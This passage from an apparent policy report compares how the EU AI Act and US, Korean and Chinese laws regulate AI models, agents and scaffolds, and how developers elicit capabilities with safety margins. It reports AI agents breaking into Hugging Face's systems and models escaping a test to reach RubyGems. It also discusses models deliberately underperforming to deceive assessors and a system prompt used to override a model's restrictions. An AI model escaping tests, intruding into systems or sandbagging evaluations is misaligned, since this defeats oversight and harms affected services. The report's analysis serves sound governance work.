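The heavier duties in Chapter V apply only to GPAI models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model gets this status if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3 defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced GPAI models. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will.

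The presumption does not account for scaffolds, tools or inference budgets. Suppose a model took 3 × 10^24 operations to train. An enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, on the scale that Davidson and colleagues used, would raise its score to the level expected of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations. That is above the threshold, but the presumption still would not apply, because the enhancement does not change the amount of compute used in training.

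Regulators could measure capabilities more directly. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes using principal components analysis to condense many correlated benchmark scores into a few underlying measures, then identifying the models that score highly on those measures. The method would still need a rule about how to run each benchmark. Claude Opus 5's score on command-line tasks varied widely between scaffolds, so its ranking would depend partly on the scaffold, which is software outside the model.

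Article 51(1)(b) also allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute. Point (e) covers the results of capability evaluations, including the model's level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". Recital 111 repeats both factors and adds the number of business and end users.

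### Whose tools count?

The Act does not specify who must supply those tools. If a software company connects a model to laboratory equipment, the Commission might treat that as a reason to designate the model, which would put new duties on a developer that had no part in making the connection.

The wording gives some support to counting other people's tools. A model gains access to a tool only when someone builds a system around it, so point (e) would have almost nothing to refer to if the Commission had to ignore everything outside the model. Article 51(1)(b) mentions a model's impact as well as its capabilities, and Article 3 defines systemic risk partly by reasonably foreseeable effects that can spread "across the value chain", which includes the companies that build on the model.

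On the other hand, the Commission designates the model, and the duties fall on its provider. The provider may not know what tools its customers have connected, and it cannot disconnect them if the weights are public. Systemic risk must also be specific to the high-impact capabilities of GPAI models, and a payment system that one bank connects is not a capability of the model. If any customer's tool could change the model's status, the separation in Recital 97 would provide little legal certainty.

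The Commission's wording allows a position between these. Its guidance on agents refers to the "tool use of the model", which suggests that the Commission is interested in how well the model uses tools rather than who owns them. On that reading, the Commission could test a model with tools that users commonly connect, such as a web browser, a command line and a code editor, and count the results as evidence about the model. One customer's private payment system would be relevant only to the rules for that customer's agent. This seems the most sensible interpretation, but the text does not require it.

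The question matters most for smaller models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have systemic risk, whatever tools it has. A smaller model that performs unusually well in a good scaffold would face the heavier duties only if the model itself had high-impact capabilities or the Commission designated it.

### Do the existing definitions suffice?

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk answered, as of July 2026, that an agent will typically contain at least one GPAI model and count as an AI system because it has some form of interface. It therefore considered the Act's definitions of GPAI models and AI systems "sufficient to cover AI agents" and said the existing rules apply. The Commission also calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary" and mentions a call for tenders that includes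 work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

On April 16, 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had given a slightly different account. She said the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, along with the transparency rules for generative AI, while the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). That description suits a broad assistant such as Claude Code better than a narrow loan agent. The general-purpose category also carries few duties of its own, so a company would still have to work out separately whether its agent's use is high-risk.

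Few scholars dispute that the definitions cover agents, but critics argue that the duties attached to those definitions suit agents poorly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act rests on three assumptions that are unreliable for agents: that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company in the chain has a distinct role.

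Their main illustration is an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to staff who asked. A later version, with better models and a second AI agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. A supposedly identical configuration then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A test in Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to its performance there. Running a vending machine is also not a listed high-risk use, so the Act would not have required a test of accuracy or robustness.

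Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's standards for high-risk systems fit long tasks poorly. An accuracy standard makes sense for a system that produces one prediction at a time, but an agent can take many individually reasonable steps and still fail at the job. Human oversight is awkward for a product meant to work with little supervision. Agents also worsen the information gaps between the companies involved. The model's developer knows how it trained the model, the agent's builder knows the scaffold, and the deployer sees what actually happens.

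Nannini and colleagues are less critical of the Act's structure. They describe the lack of a category for agents as a deliberate choice to regulate systems by function, so that legislators don't have to rewrite the definitions whenever the technology changes. On their account, an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. They therefore advise providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The inventory would show the agent's tools and permissions much more clearly than a description of the underlying model could.

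But Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Technical standards are meant to explain how providers can comply, but most of the relevant drafts had not reached public consultation by early 2026. Neither paper thus contradicts the Commission's answer about what the Act covers, but that answer does much less to show whether a company can follow the rules or whether following them would make its agent safe. A new category for agents would not by itself solve either problem, since regulators would still have to decide how to test an agent whose performance depends on where someone uses it.

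### Who supervises the model and the agent?

Only the Commission enforces the model rules, while national authorities generally enforce the system rules. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this division can slow the response when an agent causes trouble, because it may be unclear whether the fault lies in the model or in the product around it.

The Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, closes part of that gap. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises an AI system based on a GPAI model if the same provider, or companies within the same corporate group, developed both. It also supervises AI systems that are part of the very large platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. Several kinds of system remain with national authorities even when one company develops everything:

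- systems connected with products that have their own EU safety laws;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems that law enforcement, border authorities or financial institutions provide;
- systems for the administration of justice.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, and order a company to give it access to a system and explain it. It can accept binding commitments, impose fines, or impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has four months to announce whether it will.

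A single supervisor now oversees Anthropic's duties for Claude Code, both as provider of the model and as provider of the product. If a start-up sells a nearly identical coding agent built on Claude, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the agent. The difference depends on who owns the companies, not on how dangerous either agent is. National authorities still supervise customers of both products as deployers.

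The AI Office supervises Anthropic, which provides Claude, the model in the bank's loan agent, and a national authority supervises the bank. If Claude's training caused a faulty loan decision, the national authority could order the bank to correct its agent, but it would need the AI Office to take up the problem with Anthropic.

The Omnibus also adds the phrase "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in Annex XIV, an administrative list of codes that describe which kinds of AI an outside assessor is competent to examine. Agents appear in the last code, which is for emerging technologies that the other codes do not cover. A separate code for generative systems based on GPAI models also seems to describe most current agents. Neither code creates duties for the companies that build agents.

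### Agents that stay inside the company

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, and some models never leave the company. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its public release. Companies can use such models for legal or personnel work and, increasingly, for AI research. It is unclear how far the Act applies to models used internally, because it borrows much of its language from laws on products that companies sell.

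The case for applying the system rules starts with the phrase "putting into service", which Article 3 defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The definition of an AI system does not distinguish between a company's staff and its customers. Pistillo also notes that the Act covers deployers located in the EU, and some companies outside the EU if people inside it use their systems' output. The coverage of outside companies could be important for American developers, because their internal agents mostly run outside Europe and so are not clearly "for own use in the Union".

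Applying the model rules requires a different argument, because "putting into service" applies only to systems. A developer has to place a GPAI model on the market before Chapter V clearly covers it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider also places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others, they do not affect people's rights, and the model does not have systemic risk. A company that runs an internal coding agent on one of the most capable models could not use the exception.

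The arguments against applying the Act rely on its exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service. The final part of Recital 97 excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. But the same recital says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer could argue that a model it uses only to carry out AI research has never left the research stage that these provisions exclude.

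Pistillo proposes applying the Act to internal use unless the company developed and deployed the system specifically and solely for scientific research. That would cover an agent that writes code for the company's products or helps its personnel department, even if researchers use it too. It would still exclude a dedicated research agent, however capable.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident", according to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because they have kept it in-house.

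In September 2026 the Commission took a broad view, telling Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks lasts "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, a company cannot wait until release to begin the work. It is less clear whether the duties apply to a model the company never intends to release. They might start with pre-training for every sufficiently capable model, or reach back to pre-training only for models that eventually go on the market.

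Lawyers and legislators disagree about the AI Office's powers in such cases. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office already has the powers it needs, including access to models and independent evaluations, but lacks resources and political backing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus on how those powers apply to models still in testing. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but it cannot have a model withdrawn that was never on that market.

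The Commission has nonetheless treated at least one testing incident as reportable. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act after models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators could respond to such incidents by restricting a model's internet access until the company fixes the safety problem. That would change the configuration in which the company may run the model, but not the model's weights.

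## Which unit do laws and courts outside the EU assess?

California and New York regulate models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and place nearly all duties on the companies that train them. South Korea regulates AI systems, even in rules that depend on the amount of computing power used in training. China regulates services that companies offer to the public. None of these laws has a separate category for agents, so each applies to an agent through its underlying model, the system built around that model or the service that people use.

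### The vetoed bill that followed modified copies

California's legislature first tried to regulate the most advanced models in 2024, with SB 1047. The bill applied mainly to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The developer would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, and assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable disasters such as mass casualties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that the bill would also have placed duties on computing providers and auditors.

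The drafters expected people to change these models after release. They therefore added a second category, the "covered model derivative", which took in several kinds of copy:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy that someone had changed after training by means other than fine-tuning;
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations;
- a copy that someone had combined with other software.

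The last item describes almost any agent. A start-up of any size that put a covered model in a scaffold and gave it a payment tool would have made a derivative. Under the bill, the original developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer's tests also had to address the risks of changes made after training. In effect, these duties required the developer to consider agents that other people had not yet built.

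Fine-tuning a model made someone else responsible for it only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The result then counted as a new covered model, and whoever had fine-tuned it became its developer. Few outsiders would have reached that threshold. The fine-tuning that taught Toolformer to use its tools took about 10^19 operations, roughly one three-millionth of the required number.

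The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress were among the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly's analysis. In *Fortune* in August 2024, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made the best-known case against the bill's treatment of derivatives. Li argued that no developer can predict every use of a model, and that holding the original developer responsible for other people's changes would discourage companies from publishing weights. A developer cannot monitor or switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

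Legislators met part of this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. The $10 million threshold also relieved developers of responsibility for heavily retrained versions. But removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning costs far less than that, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the change that worried open-weight developers most. One reasonable reply is that a company that publishes weights knows people can remove the safeguards, and it has the best opportunity to test for the results beforehand.

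Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 because he was concerned that it was too restrictive and might hinder innovation, according to A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law*. In his veto message, he also objected to the unit the bill regulated. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

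### What SB 53 counts and what it examines

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the derivatives. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more operations than that, and a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies".

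If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later uses 3 × 10^25 more for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The model is then a frontier model, although neither stage alone crossed the threshold. As with the EU's threshold, scaffolds and inference budgets do not count toward the total.

SB 53 does much less to regulate changes made by outsiders. A firm that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations seems to fall outside the definition of a frontier developer, just as one that only adds tools does. SB 1047 would have treated the fine-tuned model as a derivative and kept the original developer responsible for it, but SB 53 has no such rule.

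SB 53 does address agents in its definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition includes cases where a model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does what would be theft or extortion if a human did it. Because weights alone cannot do any of this, a developer that assesses the risk properly has to give the model some tools and permissions, but the statute lets the developer choose the configuration.

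The definition excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. If an agent shuts down a power grid because of a fault in the grid's control software, the model's developer could rely on that exclusion. If the model planned the attack and chose each step, the developer would probably still have had to consider the risk, even if another company built the scaffold. The exclusion depends on what the model contributed to the harm, so an accident investigator would have to examine the whole agent to apply it.

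Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. The California Assembly's committee analysis records that they raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. A state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year under SB 1047, but under SB 53 the Department of Technology only recommends updates to the Legislature. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027.

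The department must consider how early and how easily a company can tell whether the law covers it. Training compute does well on both because developers plan their training runs in advance. The department must also consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer, which is difficult with training compute.

### Does SB 53 cover most Claude models?

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The disclosure was part of a reply to OpenAI, which had proposed that developers limit the pace of progress partly according to how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training.

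*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes post-training, so it is close to the total that SB 53 counts. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread who follows training compute closely, had estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for the Claude Opus 4 series, which would have put those models well above the threshold. Nesov now thinks some of them fall below it, but can still only guess which.

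A Claude model below the threshold is not a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is. Several consequences follow for that model:

- Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases the model.
- The company's safety framework does not have to cover the model, and neither do the summaries of internal risk that it sends to the state every three months.
- If the model causes a serious incident, the statute encourages Anthropic to report it but does not require a report.

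The law may still cover Anthropic. A single model above the threshold would make it a frontier developer, and the statute sets no date on which that status lapses. Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's models, but not all, so others could be larger. Nesov thinks Claude Fable and Claude Mythos probably exceeded 10^26. If either did, Anthropic has to publish a framework, follow it, and give its staff a way to report dangers anonymously.

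Those company-level duties do less for smaller models than they might seem to. The required framework, internal assessments and incident reports all concern the developer's "frontier models". So although the duties fall on the company, it only has to examine models above the threshold. A developer can choose to write a framework that covers everything it makes. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so that commitment might be enforceable for smaller models too, though the wording leaves this open to argument.

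The Legislature anticipated part of this problem when it found that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. But Kaplan was describing models from one of the largest AI developers, some of them at the frontier.

As training methods improve, the threshold will miss more models. Nesov estimates that improvements available in 2026 let a developer get about three times as much from the same computing power. If an older model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a new one of equal ability might take 10^26 and no longer exceed the threshold. Lowering the threshold would help for a while. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would face the EU's heavier duties but fall outside SB 53. Any fixed threshold would still need regular revision, which California has left to the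 Legislature.

The count has another gap for knowledge distillation, the common practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. SB 53 includes the original training run when a developer modifies an existing model, but it does not mention the compute used to train a separate model that supplies the outputs. The smaller model could have much of the larger one's ability and still fall below the threshold.

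### New York, Illinois and Congress

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million, so a model could fall under the law because of its origin even if its own training run was small. SB 53's definitions include no equivalent provision for distilled models.

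Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature. The amendments brought its definitions close to those in California's SB 53, and the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large frontier developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Both laws place duties only on model developers, as CSIS points out, so a bank that builds a loan agent on Claude has no duties under either.

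Illinois has since become the third state with such a law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the other two. It lists which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to make as it implements the law.

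As of late November 2026, Congress had neither passed a comparable law nor overridden the state ones. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Proposals for federal legislation differ over what should happen to the states:

- OpenAI has proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then barring states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).
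- Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act would set a federal floor, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe it. A floor would normally let states go further.

OpenAI's route would probably also carry the 10^26 threshold into federal law, along with its tendency to miss efficient models.

California may move first. In November 2026 a state report recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Newsom has already signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations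 to assess "AI systems and models". Mandatory testing during deployment could cover the configurations that people actually use, which SB 53 leaves largely to the developer.

### South Korea regulates systems

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, defines an AI system much as the EU does. The Act's duties fall on "AI business operators", which include companies that develop and supply AI and companies that use someone else's AI to offer a product or service.

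The Act's most detailed duties depend on how an AI system is used. A system is "high-impact" if it can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in one of the listed fields, which include medical care, hiring and loan screening. The bank's loan agent would qualify whatever model it used. The operator would have to manage the system's risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, arrange human oversight and keep records of what it had done.

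A separate safety duty depends partly on a compute threshold, which a presidential decree sets at 10^26 operations of cumulative training. The decree adds criteria on how advanced and how risky the system is, so a large training run alone does not trigger the duty. The threshold applies to the model, but the Act requires the operator to identify, assess and reduce the risks of an AI *system* throughout its life cycle and to monitor safety incidents. That wording gives the government a better basis than SB 53 does for asking about tools or permissions that a company adds after release. A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would fall outside this duty in Korea, as it does in California, although the loan agent built on it would still be a high-impact system.

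### China regulates public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They apply when someone uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The measures would therefore probably cover a bank's loan agent if it talks to applicants, but not if only the bank's staff use it.

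The duties fall on the provider of the service, including anyone who provides it through an API, so both the company behind a model and a firm that builds an app on it can be providers. The provider is responsible for the content its service generates. If it discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it and correct the problem, for instance by further training the model. If a service could influence public opinion, it must also undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file its algorithms with the authorities.

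The Measures also address the model itself, requiring providers to use lawfully sourced training data and foundation models. The Chinese authorities handle models and apps separately. A developer files its own large model, usually after testing. The provider of an app that only calls a filed model completes a simpler registration with the local authorities and must tell users which model the app runs on.

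A February 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee indicates how the testing works. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, put them to the model and check whether at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. This assesses the answers given under test conditions, but a change to an app's system prompt could produce very different ones. A change of that kind was central to the AlienChat prosecution.

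### AlienChat and the courts

AlienChat, a companion app that let users chat with virtual characters, launched in 2023 and closed in 2024. It attracted about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid. A Shanghai court convicted its two developers in September 2025. The court sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

The evidence came from the product in use, where investigators examined about 12,500 chat segments from 150 paying users and classified more than 3,600 as obscene. The developers blamed the underlying model. They were partly right, because a system prompt cannot draw out text that a model is incapable of writing, but they had altered the system prompt in a way that overcame the model's own restrictions. According to Sun and colleagues, the court found the developers at fault because the system's components had elicited the output.

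That reasoning separates what a model can do from what someone has set it up to do. It could be applied in similar disputes by running the same model with and without the contested prompt and comparing the harmful output. The case against the app's developer is strong if nearly all of that output disappears without the prompt, but the model's developer bears more responsibility if most of it remains.

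The AlienChat case is still weak support for a general rule that responsibility lies at the system level. Only the app's developers were on trial, so the court did not have to decide whether the model's developer had done anything wrong. A criminal conviction also depends on what the defendants did and intended, whereas a regulator must decide what to test before anyone is harmed. And the developers appealed, with a hearing in January 2026.

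An American case shows that a court can treat the app as the product and still allow a claim against the model's supplier. After a 14-year-old user of Character.AI, another companion app, died by suicide, his mother sued the app's maker and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app itself rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, because the mother alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The parties later agreed to settle, so no court tested those allegations at trial.

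Companies can also defend themselves by arguing that a system's components are separate. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, told privacy regulators that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of facial data. The company has been able to keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law, so it does not show that any regulator accepted Clearview's argument.

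### The laws compared

The last column applies each law to the bank's loan agent, assuming the bank builds the agent itself on another company's model.

| Law | Trigger | Object examined | Duty holder | The loan agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Model above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or a large fine-tune of one | The model and its derivatives | Mainly the model's developer | A derivative, if the model is above the threshold |
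| California SB 53 | Model above 10^26 operations, including the developer's later training | Frontier models, and large developers' management of catastrophic risk from them | The developer that trained the model | No duties for the bank |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Close to SB 53 | Frontier models and the developer's safety framework | Large frontier developers | No duties for the bank |
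| South Korea, high-impact rules | Use in a listed field | The AI system | Companies that supply AI or use it in their services | Covered, as loan screening |
| South Korea, safety rules | At least 10^26 operations, plus further criteria | The AI system throughout its life cycle | AI business operators | Covered only if it meets the threshold and criteria |
| China's Interim Measures | A generative service for the public | The service's content, and the data and models behind it | The service provider | Probably covered only if the public uses it |
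| EU AI Act, model rules | A general-purpose model on the market, with heavier duties for systemic risk | The model | The model's provider | Duties for the model's provider only |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Use in a listed field | The AI system | Mainly the system's provider, with some duties for deployers | Covered, once the rules apply |

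## How can a model be tested for configurations that do not yet exist?

The EU's model rules require a developer to assess its most capable models before anyone knows which agents people will build on them. The developer can still assess the model, and account for those agents, by testing it inside the strongest agent the developer can build and then making allowance for stronger agents built later.

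Elicitation is assessors' effort to bring out the most a model can do. Later users may still get more out of the same model than the assessors did, and this difference is called the elicitation gap. A safety margin is an allowance for that gap.

### From a threat to a score

An assessment starts with a threat and a person or group that might carry it out. A criminal who pays for access to a model can write prompts and buy tokens. A state that steals the weights can also fine-tune them, and if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can. The assessor has to test the model with whatever additions the chosen actor could make.

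Under METR's (2024) guidelines for capability elicitation, the assessor gives the model at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and working as an agent. The assessor then runs the model in the best available scaffold, which lets it at least reason step by step, run commands, read the results and manage tasks too long for its context. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the assessor uses whichever performs best.

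The guidelines call for two sets of tasks, one for improving the agent and one for the final test. The assessor studies how the agent fails on the first set and sorts the failures into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** say nothing about ability and have an easy fix. A bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds when a little fine-tuning would stop it refusing. The assessor corrects these even during the final test, or counts the run as a success.
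- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. The assessor tries to reduce them beforehand, but any that remain in the final test count against the model.
- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, for example. The assessor can correct these during the test, or work on them beforehand and accept the rest.

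The malformed edit commands that cut short Kimi K3's runs in OpenHands look like spurious failures. An assessor following METR's method would repair each command and let the run continue. The result would estimate what the model could do in a better scaffold, without anyone having to build one.

Assessors who correct failures by hand can be swayed by wishful thinking, so METR asks for a written explanation of every failed run, which an outsider can check. It also suggests trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password. If the assessors cannot recover that ability, they might also miss one that a model conceals on its own.

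The guidelines leave the inference budget fairly open. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, is more specific. It has the assessor run an agent until its performance starts to plateau or the run costs as much as paying a skilled person to do the task. That can be a large budget. In AISI's hacking tests, a run with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and the best models usually completed tasks that take a skilled person about 14 hours. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, paying a person to do such a task would cost $1,400. If scores were still rising at 50 million tokens, the assessor could have to spend up to about 140 times as much on a run.

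At the end, the assessors declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and that they believe their safety margin is sufficient. METR recommends testing those declarations later by asking another team to beat the score and comparing the projection with what agents achieve. When it published the guidelines, METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as described. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

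### What the EU Code of Practice asks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act's model rules. Its Safety and Security Chapter covers models with systemic risk, and Recital (b) says the chapter is relevant only to the providers of those models "and not AI systems". The recital also extends the providers' assessments, as far as is "reasonably foreseeable", to the design of the surrounding system, any "other software into which the model may be integrated" and the inference budget. If Anthropic follows the Code, it has to consider the kinds of agents banks might build on Claude, but the chapter does not apply to the banks.

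The Code's glossary also defines "model" more broadly than Sun and colleagues, who include only the trained parameters and their architecture. Under the Code, one model can have many versions, including versions with different tools or safeguards, and an assessment generally has to cover all versions that contribute to the risk. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as "two configurations" of one new model, would count as two versions, so Anthropic could not assess only the one with more safeguards.

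Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation. Developers must use techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise two risks: that the assessors bring out too little, and that the model deceives them by underperforming on purpose. The appendix mentions adapting the inference budget, scaffolding and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. It then sets two minimum standards:

- Developers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario".
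- They must also "match the expected use context", for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. That context includes integrations the developer plans or is considering. It also includes those it knows people use with similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use of its own.

A developer that expects customers to use its model for programming therefore cannot test it only as a chatbot. The Code is less clear about how skilled a misuse actor the developer must imitate. For security against theft, it describes the attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It gives no such description for elicitation, so each developer decides how capable the misuse actor should be.

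The assessors must have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, engineers to find bugs and refusals that lower scores, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, developers normally define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for changes after the assessment (such as capability gains), weaknesses in the assessment (such as under-elicitation), and the chance that safeguards will fail. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number or formula.

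The developer must explain its margin in a report to the EU's AI Office. In the report, it must also state how it assumes others will build the model into systems, and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. A regulator can therefore see which future agents the developer considered.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses the hacking tier from METR's example framework. A model reaches the tier when it can succeed half the time on tasks that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer builds a strong scaffold, gives the model tools and a large budget, and finds that it succeeds half the time on tasks that would take the expert three hours.

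The developer then makes two estimates. It thinks a better-resourced team could have got 1.5 times as far with the same model today. It also expects new scaffolds and cheaper inference to double the result over the next six months, when the next report is due. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the decision depends on the margin:

| What the developer allows for | Calculation | Task length | Has the model reached the eight-hour tier? |
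|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 hours | No |
| Later gains | 3 × 2 | 6 hours | No |
| Later gains and under-elicitation | 3 × 1.5 × 2 | 9 hours | Treat it as if it has |
| Both, but with a new assessment after three months | 3 × 1.5 × √2 | 6.4 hours | Not yet |

Without a margin, the developer releases the model with its usual safeguards, but with the full margin it adds the higher tier's safeguards before release. In METR's example, the added safeguards include checking the identity of customers who want advanced hacking abilities, monitoring for criminal use, and filtering harmful outputs.

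The last row assumes steady growth, so a doubling in six months becomes a factor of about 1.4 in three months. A developer can accept a smaller margin if it promises to test again sooner or does more elicitation at the start. When AISI raised the token budget, the best models could complete hacking tasks about seven times as long as before. A developer that tested only at the lower budget would need a sevenfold margin for that change alone. If it had tested at the higher budget, its results would already include the gain, and the same margin would count it twice.

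Nobody has established what the two factors should be. The measured gains vary with the model, the task and the original set-up, and METR has described a report on quantitative research that "could inform" the margin rather than a figure to use. The developer's own record may eventually be the best guide. If users repeatedly got twice the performance from its earlier models that its assessors did, a factor of 1.5 for the next one would be too small.

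### What companies report

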